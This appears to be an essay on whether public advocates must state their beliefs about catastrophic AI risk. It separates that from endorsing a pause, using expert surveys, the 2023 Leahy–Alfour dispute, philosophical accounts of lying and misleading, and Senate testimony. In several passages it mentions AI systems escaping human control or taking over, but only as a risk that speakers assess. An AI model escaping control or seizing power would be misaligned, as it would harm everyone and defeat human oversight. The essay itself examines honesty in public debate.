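# Whether Public Advocates Must State Their Beliefs About Catastrophic AI Risk, and How That Differs from Endorsing a Policy

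## How the dispute over candour and a pause began

Some people who speak publicly about artificial intelligence believe that it could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future away from humans, but tell the public something milder. Some of them also think companies should stop building more capable systems, but campaign for smaller measures because they expect nobody in power to listen to a call to stop. People who work on AI safety disagree about whether such speakers are obliged to tell the public what they believe about the risk. They also disagree about whether speakers must say which remedy they think is right, or may back whichever one seems most likely to succeed.

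A public advocate here is anyone who tries to influence opinion or policy on AI, including campaigners, researchers, advisers, and company leaders and employees. An advocate's *risk belief* is their view of how likely an AI catastrophe is and how severe it would be. A *policy endorsement* is a public recommendation that somebody adopt a particular measure. *Candour* means saying plainly what one believes on a matter, including the part one expects the audience to dislike.

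### How seriously researchers take the risk

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes human extinction, permanent loss of human control, or harm on a comparable scale. Other people use a much lower threshold. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* summarises a study that MIT researchers published in June 2026, in which 272 experts counted more than a million deaths, or more than $100 billion in losses, as a catastrophe. The experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10% likely to reach that threshold, rather than extinction, by 2030.

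The newest large survey that asks about extinction comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, which collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report on a Hungarian news site, the group emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to researchers with recent papers at six leading venues. About 10% replied, and the analysis included 1,580 respondents. The main question was how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the probability at 10% or higher, and 26% put it at 25% or higher.

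A year earlier, the median had been 5% and the mean 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives these figures for comparison with its own audience poll. The median therefore doubled, while the mean rose by about two percentage points. The doubling probably overstates the shift, because people answer such questions in round numbers, and a median can jump from one round number to the next even when opinions change little.

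Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined an invitation to the survey's 2023 round after reading the questions. He argued in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that asking researchers for a probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI poses such a threat. AI Impacts' *FAQ* partly answers this by explaining that each respondent gets two differently worded questions on the subject, and that the four wordings used in all produced similar results. This addresses the concern that one odd phrase drove the figure, but not Dietterich's objection, since all four wordings ask about something like extinction.

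When a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worries them most, it "found a very different story", according to Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* Only 3% named existential risk as their main concern, Portfolio reports. The two results are compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of disaster at 10% and still worry more about deepfakes. Researchers also disagree outright. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that fears of an AI takeover are overblown and that centralised control of AI is the bigger danger.

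TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) presents LeCun's view alongside that of Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants superintelligence development to stop. Scher described the AI Impacts median as roughly a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all if we keep building it". The respondents had answered a broader question that also covered a future in which people survive without power. A duty of candour would presumably cover overstating what experts believe as well as understating it.

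The response rate was only 10%, so these figures can't be taken as the opinion of the field. They do show that putting the risk at 10% is ordinary among publishing AI researchers who answer such questions, so an advocate who holds that belief is not eccentric.

### The terms of the argument

A *pause* is a halt to the development of more capable AI systems. Proposals differ widely on who would halt, for how long and under what conditions. The best-known open letter of 2023 asked for six months, while other people want a stop with no end date. Some want companies to stop training larger models. Others think this would achieve little if chips and algorithms kept improving, because developers could then leap ahead as soon as the halt ended.

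A *responsible scaling policy* is a developer's own set of rules on which safeguards must accompany which level of AI capability. The company tests each new model for dangerous abilities, such as giving real help to someone who wants to build a biological weapon. If the company's tests find such an ability, it must have certain protections in place before it goes further, such as security good enough to stop thieves from copying the model. If it cannot provide them, it must pause until it can. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such policy in September 2023, drawing on work by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that the researcher Paul Christiano founded.

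The *Overton window* is the range of positions that people can voice in politics without losing standing. It is named after Joseph Overton, an analyst at an American think tank, who observed that politicians mostly choose among options the public already finds acceptable. Because the window moves, an advocate has to both win something inside the current window and shift the window, and these two jobs can conflict.

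The last term, *pro tanto duty*, comes from moral philosophy and means a duty that has real weight but that other reasons can outweigh. W. D. Ross, who gave the idea its classic treatment in 1930 under the name "prima facie duty", used the example of a promise to meet a friend. Someone who can prevent a serious accident by missing the appointment should miss it, but the promise still counted for something, so they owe the friend an explanation. If candour about AI risk is a duty of this kind, it still has weight when candour has drawbacks, and advocates may set it aside only if those drawbacks are serious enough to outweigh it.

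### The accusation of October 2023

In October 2023, about a month after Anthropic published its policy, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture posted *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, an attack on their own allies. They said they had talked about a pause with safety researchers, investors and politicians, and that too many of these people reasoned in the same way. These people thought it would be good if progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system as capable as people across the board) stopped, but that it wouldn't, so they should push for what was feasible. They believed that calling for something outside the Overton window would make others take them less seriously on the feasible measures. They therefore thought they should be tactical about what they said, while avoiding outright lies.

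Leahy and Alfour argued that hiding one's beliefs is lying when it predictably misleads people. They also thought it was bad strategy. An advocate who feels stuck in the Overton window, they wrote, should notice that "YOU ARE the Overton window". Their main example was the responsible scaling policy. In their telling, safety researchers praised these policies loudly but kept quiet about their private view that all AGI progress should stop, so politicians took Leahy and Alfour for a fringe. They called Christiano "the loudest silence" among these researchers.

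The model statement they wanted people to make has two parts. The first is that in a saner world AGI progress would already have stopped, and the second is that, unless it does stop, there is a more than 10% chance that everybody dies. They imagined ARC and Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, putting both parts in one press release. The first part is a verdict on policy and the second is a belief about risk with a policy condition attached, so somebody who accepts that AI might well kill everyone could still reject the statement as a whole.

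Several people in the Leahy and Alfour thread did reject it. One commenter, who was friendly with many of the groups under attack, put the overall chance of doom at about 35%, but warned that the number was not well considered. The commenter thought that well-implemented scaling policies, if a regulator made them compulsory, could bring the risk below 5%, partly by stopping development where that looked necessary. Someone with those beliefs could not honestly sign the model statement, because they do not think a full stop is the only way to get the risk below 10%. The commenter was still happy for people and organisations to state their views on the risk clearly.

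The accusation fits Christiano poorly. In a reply in the thread, evidently his own, he denied that he had ever hidden his views. He wrote that he often pointed out that building AI later and more slowly would lower catastrophic risk, and that he usually added that this looked costly and politically hard and so called for clearer evidence. Meanwhile, a truck was circling Parliament Square in London with a video of him giving a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover and a 50% chance of doom overall. The group behind the truck, Control AI, whose director also worked at Conjecture, campaigned against responsible scaling policies. Its campaign depended on Christiano having stated a belief about risk in public.

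### The reply that separated the two questions

The most useful answer came during a side argument about Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US government. A senator had asked a panel what risk AGI posed and how soon it might matter, and Matheny began his answer with "I don't know". One participant thought this might count as a lie by the standards under discussion. Another commenter found the answer somewhat disappointing but thought calling it a lie was a stretch. This commenter then drew a distinction that Leahy and Alfour had not made, saying that people should clearly state that they think there is a catastrophic risk but should not have to state that they think "we should pause".

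By this commenter's account the first demand had largely been met already. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had publicly given a probability of disaster, and the heads of the leading companies had signed a statement on extinction risk. What Leahy and Alfour mainly wanted was the second thing, and there the commenter refused, on the ground that a generic pause imposed by governments would be poor policy. (The commenter compared it to pressing climate scientists to endorse "degrowth".)

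This reply separates the two questions from the start, treating the risk belief as something advocates ought to state and the choice of policy as something to argue on the merits. The survey gives this separation some support. AI Impacts also asked which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic, and Portfolio reports that 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. If the same people answered both questions, then even if everyone who chose a slower pace was among the 51% who put the risk at 10% or more, a third of that group did not choose it. Believing that the risk is large therefore does not by itself commit anyone to supporting a slowdown, let alone a pause.

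But the reply doesn't address the harder case. An advocate who considers a pause bad policy isn't hiding a belief, and it would be odd to demand that they call for one. Leahy and Alfour were describing an advocate who thinks a stop would be best, judges it unwinnable, and talks only about the second-best measure. That person can't defend their silence by saying a pause would be poor policy, because they don't believe it.

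Another comment in the thread shows how such a person might speak. The commenter said publicly that they would press a magic button to stop all AGI progress for 50 years, but did not think it very important to get everyone else to say the same. This is a view about what would be ideal if politics were no obstacle, rather than a belief about risk or an endorsement of a policy. An advocate can state it while campaigning for a more modest policy.

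The dispute continued in a published dialogue, *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*. One of the two speakers, who had worked at Conjecture and since moved to Washington, agreed that people who withhold their full beliefs make honesty harder for others. But this speaker thought "lying" and "cowardice" were the wrong words, and had grown more sympathetic to people working with government. The other speaker sympathised with advocates who find the risk hard to explain to a newcomer, but much less with answers like Matheny's, where the questioner had already raised the subject.

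### What became of the scaling policies

Other developers soon adopted the idea. OpenAI published a comparable framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish such rules and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their own thresholds. The commitments later began to weaken. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to let it adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

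Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and dropped the pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards. The new version relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A commenter in the Leahy and Alfour thread foresaw this in 2023, writing that without objective tests that every company had signed up to, a developer might well not stop, because it could always argue that "it doesn't help if only we pause". The sceptics therefore have the stronger argument so far about the worth of voluntary scaling policies. The charge of dishonesty is a separate matter, since people who endorsed the policies in 2023 may have sincerely expected them to hold, and some had in mind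 rules that a regulator would enforce. But the pause is no longer a reason to back these policies, so anyone who still recommends them needs a different one.

Public statements of belief about AI risk have become much easier to find. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned, warning that the companies were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported him. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote in a post quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), and he put the chance above 10% within a decade. He said this was his personal view, not the company's, and later added that the risk from present models was low, according to the Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm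 Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

The complaint about candour has persisted despite these plain statements. In remarks published in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Coxon said that executives choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. Positions on remedies have shifted, but the dispute continues. In 2023, Leahy and Alfour complained that Amodei presented a moratorium as the extreme end of an extreme position. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that on 12 September 2026 Amodei himself called for a slower pace of development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at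 both OpenAI and Google DeepMind and puts the chance of extinction at about one in two, thought this was too little. He said that the companies exaggerate how much they need one another's cooperation and that any of them could simply stop.

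## Lying, misleading and keeping silent

Leahy and Alfour said that hiding a belief is lying if it predictably leads people to believe something false. Many of the people they had in mind would answer that they never said anything untrue. The two sides could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether anyone lied, because they use the word "lie" differently. Philosophers disagree about the word too, and some of their distinctions help clarify what AI advocates are doing when they don't state their beliefs.

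### What counts as a lie

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the most widely accepted definition of lying is making a statement you believe to be false to another person, intending that person to believe it. The statement doesn't have to be false. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tries to fool his interrogators by telling them that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. The comrade turns out to be there, but the prisoner still lied. By the same definition, a researcher who sincerely tells the public that AI poses no danger is not lying, even if they are wrong.

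Under this definition, a lie requires a statement, so nobody can lie by leaving something out. Silence counts as a statement only where people have agreed in advance what it means. The encyclopedia gives the case of Eric Luis Meza, a prospective juror in California who did not raise his hand in response to questions. The court took this as a negative answer and found him guilty of perjury.

Some writers define lying more widely. The psychologist Paul Ekman counts withholding information as lying if the person means to deceive, even if they say nothing. Leahy and Alfour didn't invent their usage, though it is the less common one. But the wider definition leaves no separate word for saying what one believes to be false, which most of the accused advocates were careful to avoid. The narrow definition keeps this distinction, and people who don't lie in the narrow sense can still be criticised.

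### Misleading people with true statements

To mislead here means to lead an audience to a false belief through true statements. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she also went on a date with him the night before.

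The philosopher H. P. Grice explained why this works. People in a conversation assume that the others are cooperating, which includes saying as much as the purpose of the conversation requires and staying relevant. A listener uses this assumption to infer something the speaker's words don't state, which Grice called an *implicature*. In his best-known example, a teacher writes a reference for a student who wants a philosophy job, and says only that the student's English is excellent and his attendance regular. The reader concludes that the student is bad at philosophy, because the teacher would have mentioned something better if he could.

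In the dispute over responsible scaling policies, commenters on the Leahy and Alfour thread argued about what ARC implied by calling its proposal a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. One said the phrase didn't imply that there were no better options. Another replied that it loosely suggested that a pause wasn't a sensible goal or even worth arguing about. The first commenter then weakened this claim, saying that the phrase "doesn't strongly imply" this. Grice pointed out that a speaker can cancel an implicature by adding a few words. The second commenter thought ARC could easily have done so by saying that the choice between scaling policies and a pause was a complex question that needed more analysis.

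In *Lying, Misleading, and What is Said* (2012), Saul distinguishes lying from misleading but rejects the common view that misleading is generally less wrong. Her definition of lying depends on what the speaker literally says. Leaving aside slips of the tongue, metaphor, exaggeration and irony, a person lies if they say something they believe to be false in a "warranting context", where they take themselves to be guaranteeing the truth of their words. Her main example of misleading is Bill Clinton's statement about Monica Lewinsky, "There is no improper relationship." Because he used the present tense, the sentence was true if the affair was over by then.

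Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Lying, Misleading, and What is Said*, a review of Saul's book, sets out one of the better defences of the common view that lying is worse than misleading. The defence, which Jonathan Adler found in Kant, is that a liar is fully responsible for the listener's false belief, while a misleader is only partly responsible because the listener is a rational adult who drew the inference. Saul replies by comparing two mugging victims, one who keeps to safe streets and one who wanders through a dangerous area with a bulging wallet on show. The second did more to bring the crime about, but the mugger is no less to blame. The reviewer agrees that causing something is different from being to blame for it, but finds the comparison unsettling because a reckless victim can be mugged without doing anything further, whereas a misled listener has to form the false belief.

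This objection doesn't help an advocate much. Somebody who picks their words because they expect the listener to draw a certain inference can hardly blame the listener for drawing it. In the case of AI, the listener is also often a politician or journalist who can't independently check what an expert privately thinks. Avoiding outright lies is therefore a weak defence for an advocate who means to leave a false impression. It is a better defence for one who didn't foresee the inference, since Saul's argument is about deliberate misleading.

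### Withholding, evading and substituting

Withholding means not saying something one believes, without asserting anything false. Philosophers disagree about whether this can amount to deception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the view that keeping someone ignorant is different from deceiving them, just as not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from thinking it is Riga. But Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan held in a well-known 1977 paper that people can deceive by omission. In one example, an employee lets someone believe a news story that the chief executive resigned for health reasons, although the employee knows the company forced him out for mismanaging funds.

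*Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* describes a position between these two. Ellin counts deliberate withholding as deception when the uninformed person "is misled into drawing a false conclusion". This distinction applies well to the AI dispute. Most people have never wondered what a particular policy adviser thinks about extinction, so the adviser's silence leaves them ignorant. But a senator who listens to the same adviser for an hour and concludes that experts aren't worried has formed a false belief.

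Two other ways of holding back come up often. Evading a direct question means responding without stating the belief the question calls for. Presenting a substitute concern means offering a sincere but lesser worry in place of the speaker's main one. The table uses the example of a hypothetical adviser who privately puts the chance of an AI takeover at 25%.

| What the adviser does | Example |
|---|---|
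| Lies | "I don't believe AI could ever escape human control." |
| Misleads | "Plenty of serious researchers think a takeover is science fiction." |
| Withholds | Gives a talk on chip exports and never mentions a takeover. |
| Evades a direct question | Asked about a takeover: "Whatever happens, we need better testing." |
| Presents a substitute concern | "I worry about terrorists using AI to make a virus." |

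These categories overlap. The remark about terrorists may be innocent in a meeting about terrorism but seriously misleading as an answer to "What worries you most?"

### Alfour's wider definition

After Leahy and Alfour's post, some readers objected that a lie of omission isn't a lie. Alfour replied in a second post that lying means communicating "anti-information", which predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes. This covers false statements, omissions and misdirection, and a person can do it by accident. He reserves the word "liar" for someone who lies in a predictable pattern, and he means it to describe present behaviour, which might change if, for example, the person left their job.

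Alfour also thinks that honest people can lie consistently. A newcomer joins a group, raises reasonable concerns, and hears answers the group has polished over years of dealing with newcomers. The newcomer is sincerely persuaded and repeats the answers in public. In his view, good intentions then no longer matter much, because what the person says reflects the group's incentives more than any search for truth.

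One commenter on the original post had already raised a counterexample to this definition of lying. The commenter takes iron supplements once a week but doesn't mention this in short conversations, so people wrongly assume the commenter doesn't take them. If that were a lie, an honest person would have to tell everyone "tons of minutiae" about themselves. The commenter thought Grice's ideas could fix the definition, since nobody expects to hear about supplements.

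Readers of the second post raised harder cases. One asked Alfour for his five most controversial political opinions and said that declining to answer would be lying by omission. Another mentioned a president who doesn't disclose the details of military hardware. This reader also knew a lot of confidential information through work, which affected many of their other beliefs. If asked about one of those beliefs, they could give their real view and perhaps reveal the secret, or give the view they would have held without the confidential information. They weren't sure that either answer was honest.

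Alfour wrote that lying can be justified, as when a murderer at the door asks where a friend is hiding, and that it can be harmless, as in a game that involves bluffing. He also thought people should be free to lie about their private lives, since the public has no claim to know, for example, whether a famous person is gay. These exceptions are sensible, but they mean that calling an advocate's silence a lie doesn't show that it was wrong. Alfour still has to show that the public has a claim to know what AI experts think about extinction. He argues that societies need very high standards of honesty when the subject is the survival of humanity, but that argument works equally well whether or not silence counts as lying.

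The word "predictably" causes more trouble. A reader asked who would do the predicting. It can't be the speaker at the time, if people can lie by accident. It can't be the listeners either, because they would discount what they heard. If it is someone who knows the truth, nobody can apply the definition to a question that is still open. Yann LeCun sincerely thinks that fears of an AI takeover are overblown. People who are sure he is wrong could say that he predictably makes his audience more wrong, and so call him a liar under this definition for saying what he believes. The complaint about hidden beliefs needs only the half of the definition about what the speaker believes, which does not have this problem.

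One argument against Alfour was that a witness swears to tell "the truth, the whole truth, and nothing but the truth", and that "the whole truth" would be unnecessary if omissions were already lies. He thought this was the worst feedback he had received. The oath does show that ordinary usage separates omissions from lies, but it also shows that people sometimes demand the whole truth, and a witness then can't excuse an omission by pointing out that every sentence was accurate. The philosopher Jonathan Webber likewise treats such an oath as a special context, which might change how bad misleading is compared with lying.

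### A test for when silence misleads

The case of the iron supplements suggests a better test than Alfour's. The test is whether this audience, in this setting, would reasonably expect a speaker who held the belief to mention it. If so, the audience will take silence as a sign that the speaker doesn't hold it. Otherwise, they will learn almost nothing from the silence.

A little arithmetic shows how much depends on the expectation. Suppose a listener starts with a probability *p* that the speaker believes in a serious risk of takeover, and thinks that a speaker with this belief would mention it in this setting with probability *m*. Suppose too that a speaker without the belief would never claim to have it. After the speaker has stayed silent, the listener should put the probability of the belief at

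*p*(1 − *m*) / (1 − *pm*).

If *p* is 50% and *m* is only 5%, silence lowers the listener's estimate to about 49%. If *m* is 90%, it falls to about 9%. The listener reasons correctly in both cases, but the estimate misses the truth when the speaker holds the belief and stays silent for reasons the listener doesn't know about.

The most obvious way to raise *m* is to ask a direct question, because someone who has a view on extinction would normally give it when asked. The topic of the conversation also matters, as does the speaker's expertise, because people expect a specialist in AI risk to mention the largest AI risk they know of. Other speakers can also raise *m*. If two panellists have just dismissed a danger, the audience will expect a third who disagrees to say so.

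An advocate's silence can mislead many listeners even if it doesn't mislead an experienced lobbyist. An advocate might reply that everybody knows people in politics hold things back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case, proposed by Thomas Carson, in which two hardened negotiators routinely misstate their final price, each aware that the other does the same. Carson thinks they aren't guaranteeing the truth of what they say, so on his definition they aren't lying. Likewise, an audience that fully understood how AI policy advisers talk would set *m* low and learn little from their silence. But a negotiator knows that the other side wants a better price, while a senator may have no idea that an expert privately expects a disaster, and people watching at home have even less reason to suspect it.

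The word "reasonably" also protects speakers, because it means an advocate isn't responsible for every strange conclusion that somebody draws from what they left out. The test doesn't require an intention to deceive, so silence can count as misleading without proof that the speaker meant to mislead. The test also doesn't settle whether advocates owe the public a statement of their belief even when nobody would expect one.

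### Matheny's answer to Senator Peters

On 8 March 2023, Gary Peters, who chaired the U.S. Senate's homeland security committee, ended a hearing on AI by asking about AGI, and Jason Matheny replied that he didn't know. The commenter who raised the case said Peters had asked how concerned people should be about catastrophic risks from AI. The question in the official transcript, *Senate Hearing 118-25*, is less direct. Peters mentioned warnings about human-like AI and the "apocalyptic, scary stories" people tell, then asked what risks AGI posed, "how likely is that actually in the near future", and how fast things were moving.

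A commenter who had watched the video argued that Matheny was expressing uncertainty about when AGI would arrive, not about how dangerous it would be. The transcript gives some support to the view that the exchange was mainly about timing. After the first witness answered, Peters explained that he was asking about "the probability of even more powerful systems". Matheny said that some measures were important whether AGI was nearer or farther off than people thought. He named standards with outside tests or audits, oversight of the hardware supply chain to show where large amounts of computing power go, and more expertise among policymakers.

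On the other reading, Peters wanted to know whether the apocalyptic stories were true. The other two witnesses seem to have understood the question this way, at least in part. Alexandra Givens left the likelihood to her more technical colleagues and said that advanced systems would raise today's problems in "supercharged" form. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had worked at the White House science office, said that AGI didn't keep him up at night, because the problems in the apocalyptic visions were the same ones people already faced. Matheny spoke last, after one expert had said that AGI brought no new kind of danger and another had said something close to it.

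Peters's question covered both timing and danger, so neither reading is simply wrong. "I do not know" was an honest and sufficient reply about timing. But if Matheny thought a catastrophe was a serious possibility, it was an evasion about danger, and the two earlier answers made it more misleading than it would have been alone. His critics assumed he thought so, but the hearing doesn't establish that. The answer also doesn't meet the narrow definition of a lie, since a person can take a risk very seriously and honestly not know how large it is. Arthur Conmy, who took part in the argument, eventually agreed that it seemed "a case of intentionally not discussing risk", though he still didn't think Peters had asked point-blank.

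Matheny was much more direct earlier in the same hearing. When Peters asked how concerned people should be about AI systems that find biotoxins or chemical weapons, Matheny answered that countries with a history of biological weapons programmes "greatly concern me", and explained how AI could speed up work on enhanced pathogens. He could have answered the last question as directly while keeping all of his uncertainty and misleading nobody. Another commenter suggested he might have said that he didn't know and that such forecasting is very hard, but that from years of following the research he found the catastrophic concerns credible.

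### Altman's answer to Senator Blumenthal

Sam Altman faced a clearer question on 16 May 2023, when he testified to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) records that Blumenthal had the witnesses swear to tell the whole truth. Blumenthal had already said in his opening remarks that "perhaps the biggest nightmare" for him was the loss of huge numbers of jobs. In his opening statement, Altman spoke of "serious risks" and suggested that the government might license models above a certain level of capability, but he didn't mention extinction.

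Blumenthal then quoted Altman, who had written years earlier that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, repeated that jobs were his own biggest nightmare, and asked what Altman's was and whether he shared the concern. Altman talked about jobs, saying that he expected a significant impact, that its form was very hard to predict, and that he was optimistic that better jobs would follow.

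The audience had good reason to expect Altman to state the belief, because the senator had asked for his worst fear and put the sentence about human existence to him. Altman could say in his defence that the question had two parts and he answered the one about jobs. But Blumenthal had also suggested, mistakenly, that the sentence itself was about jobs, and Altman didn't correct him. This is much like the employee who doesn't correct the story about the chief executive. The answer could mislead even if everything Altman said about jobs was sincere.

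Another witness, Gary Marcus, pointed out the omission, telling the senators that he didn't think Altman's worst fear was about employment and that Altman hadn't said what it was. Given another chance, Altman said he feared that the industry would do significant harm to the world, and that the technology could go quite wrong. This answer was more candid but still vague. In an interview that January, he had said that the bad case was "lights out for all of us", a remark that the truck outside Parliament later played to passers-by. Since his views were already public, he can't have been trying to keep them secret, but a senator who relied on his first answer alone would still have misunderstood his warning.

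### The adviser who talks about bioweapons

The most common case probably involves no direct question. Eli Tyre described it in a comment on the Leahy and Alfour post. He had talked with people in AI policy while helping to evaluate a grant, though he stressed that he was far from the real work. He thought many of them say things they believe but leave out other beliefs that sound so extreme that stating them would damage their credibility. His main example is an adviser who promotes regulation of advanced AI by arguing that AI could help somebody build a biological weapon. The adviser does think this is a real danger within about 15 years, but worries more about an AI takeover and talks about bioweapons because that concern is easier to defend and easier to get others to take seriously.

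Tyre didn't call this a lie, because the adviser isn't making up the danger and people in politics normally leave many beliefs unsaid. He would call it a lie if someone asked the adviser directly about a takeover and the adviser implied a lower risk than they privately believed. He suspected that many advisers would do this, but admitted he had no specific evidence. He also accepted that some would say they really don't know which risk is bigger.

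Whether the adviser misleads anyone depends on the meeting. If a congressional aide has invited them to discuss a bill on laboratory security, the aide won't expect to hear about takeover, so leaving it out doesn't mislead. If the aide asks what worries the adviser most about AI, an adviser who worries most about takeover would be lying to answer "bioweapons". The case is more difficult when the adviser comes as an expert on catastrophic AI risk to explain why the government should act, and talks only about bioweapons. The aide would reasonably expect an expert to start with the biggest danger, or at least mention it, and will conclude that bioweapons are the biggest.

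That false belief can affect decisions. An aide who thinks bioweapons are the whole problem might prefer tighter controls on the companies that make synthetic DNA, which would do little about a system that escapes human control. The adviser might then oppose the idea as inadequate for reasons the aide has never heard. The adviser could prevent this by saying early on that bioweapons are only part of what worries them, that they are more concerned about losing control of AI systems, and that today's proposal deals with bioweapons. Tyre's own advice was to work out in advance an answer that is honest and doesn't undermine the adviser's other commitments.

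### Soares's candid and evasive sentences

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks advisers like this should say much more. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) describes a dinner with an elected official at which he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. Instead of sharing their belief that superintelligence might kill everyone, they raised other concerns, the boldest of which was that future AIs might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official replied that his own worries were much bigger, and that superintelligence might wipe everyone out, starting in as little as three years.

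In the discussion below the post, Soares gave examples of what he wanted and didn't want. One sentence he approved of was "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death." Another was that the race towards superintelligence is ridiculously risky and humanity shouldn't be running it. A third came from an imagined developer who thinks all AI companies should ideally shut down but is building superintelligence anyway, expecting to do it better than the next person. Soares thought the developer's conduct was perhaps a bit cowardly, but the statement was courageous if true of the speaker.

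The sentences Soares rejected sound more reasonable. One speaker says everyone can agree that it would be bad if AI helped terrorists make bioweapons. Another asks the listener to care even if the chance of disaster is very small, because the consequences would be so huge. A third says companies put civilisation at risk in "unlikely but extreme cases" and should manage those "tail risks". Soares's objection to each applies to a speaker who privately believes the danger is pressing or substantial. Someone who doesn't believe this can be candid in saying the same things. A commenter recalled that the AI researcher Quintin Pope had put the chance of doom at around 1%, and somebody with that view could truthfully talk about small chances and huge consequences.

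The two groups therefore differ in how the words relate to the speaker's belief. A commenter proposed a grammatical difference, since the approved sentences use "I" while the others use "we can all agree". The second wording can put pressure on the listener, but grammar can't be the main difference, because "I worry about tail risks" would still hide the view of somebody who thinks disaster is likely. Politeness doesn't separate the groups either. Soares says that an advocate can politely tell a senator that he needn't agree, state the belief, and offer to work together where their interests overlap. His test is whether the speaker has "actually just straightforwardly named the key issue".

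He is especially critical of the word "risks". He writes that if a car is heading for the edge of a cliff, it is a bit cowardly to suggest a talk about "gravity risks" when one could shout "STOP". The vaguer word lets a speaker treat the danger as tiny at one time and large at another. He also thinks mild legislation can suggest that its supporters aren't very worried.

Soares's standard is stricter than the test for misleading silence. If an aide asks only about laboratory security, an adviser who discusses only that misleads nobody, but doesn't name the key issue either. Soares acknowledges that some people at such meetings care a great deal about bioweapons. He suggests imagining that the whole world already considered the race to superintelligence suicidal, and asking whether they would still want to deal with bioweapons first. An adviser who would instead switch at once to superintelligence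 is presenting bioweapons as a substitute for their main concern.

Soares's own examples also go beyond beliefs about risk. "This is your most likely cause of death" expresses the speaker's estimate of the danger, but "humanity shouldn't be doing it" is a judgement about what people ought to do. Another commenter, taking the view of somebody who puts the chance of disaster at 25%, said they could broadcast their uncertainty but could not honestly say "this is ridiculous and should stop". They saw many ways a movement to stop AI might make things worse, and compared it to the Iranian leftists who confidently demanded an end to the Shah's regime without knowing what would replace it. When Soares's side pressed them, the commenter agreed to say more often that they wished people just wouldn't build such systems, but still wouldn't call for a stop without specifying what kind.

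## From believing in a risk to endorsing a policy

The commenter who put the chance of disaster at 25% accepted one claim but refused another. There are several more claims between stating a probability and demanding action on it. The table lists five things an advocate might say, from an estimate of the risk to a request for votes.

| Statement | What else the speaker has to believe |
|---|---|
| "There is a 20% chance of catastrophe." | Something about what counts as a catastrophe, over what period, and how people will respond to the danger |
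| "That risk is unacceptable." | The benefits of AI don't justify a risk this large, and there is something better to do than run it |
| "In a saner world we would stop." | If everyone cooperated, stopping would be better than carrying on |
| "Governments should adopt this pause now." | This pause would work with the governments that exist, its side effects would be tolerable, and waiting would be worse |
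| "Support this bill." | The text would bring the policy about, and backing it today is better than backing another bill or waiting |

Accepting a lower row doesn't commit anyone to the rows above it. A person might support a bill on AI testing because they worry about fraud, while thinking talk of extinction is silly.

### What each statement takes for granted

Even an estimate of the risk depends on a guess about policy, because the danger depends on what people do about it. The commenter who put the chance of doom at about 35%, for example, thought that compulsory scaling policies could cut it sharply. Two people may both say "20%" when one means the risk if companies carry on as they are and the other means the risk given that governments will probably step in. The second person, who is already counting on governments, is more worried about the present course. An advocate can avoid this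 confusion by adding a phrase such as "if nothing changes".

Calling the risk unacceptable requires a value judgement. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, 2026) quotes Nate Soares comparing AI to a bridge. Soares described experts as disagreeing over whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90%. If engineers disagreed like this about a bridge, he said, it would close immediately. Most people would agree to close the bridge, because drivers lose little by taking another road. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases has much more to weigh against the risk. The comparison also assumes an authority that can close the bridge, and no such authority exists for AI. It therefore supports the judgement that the risk is unacceptable much better than it supports any particular halt.

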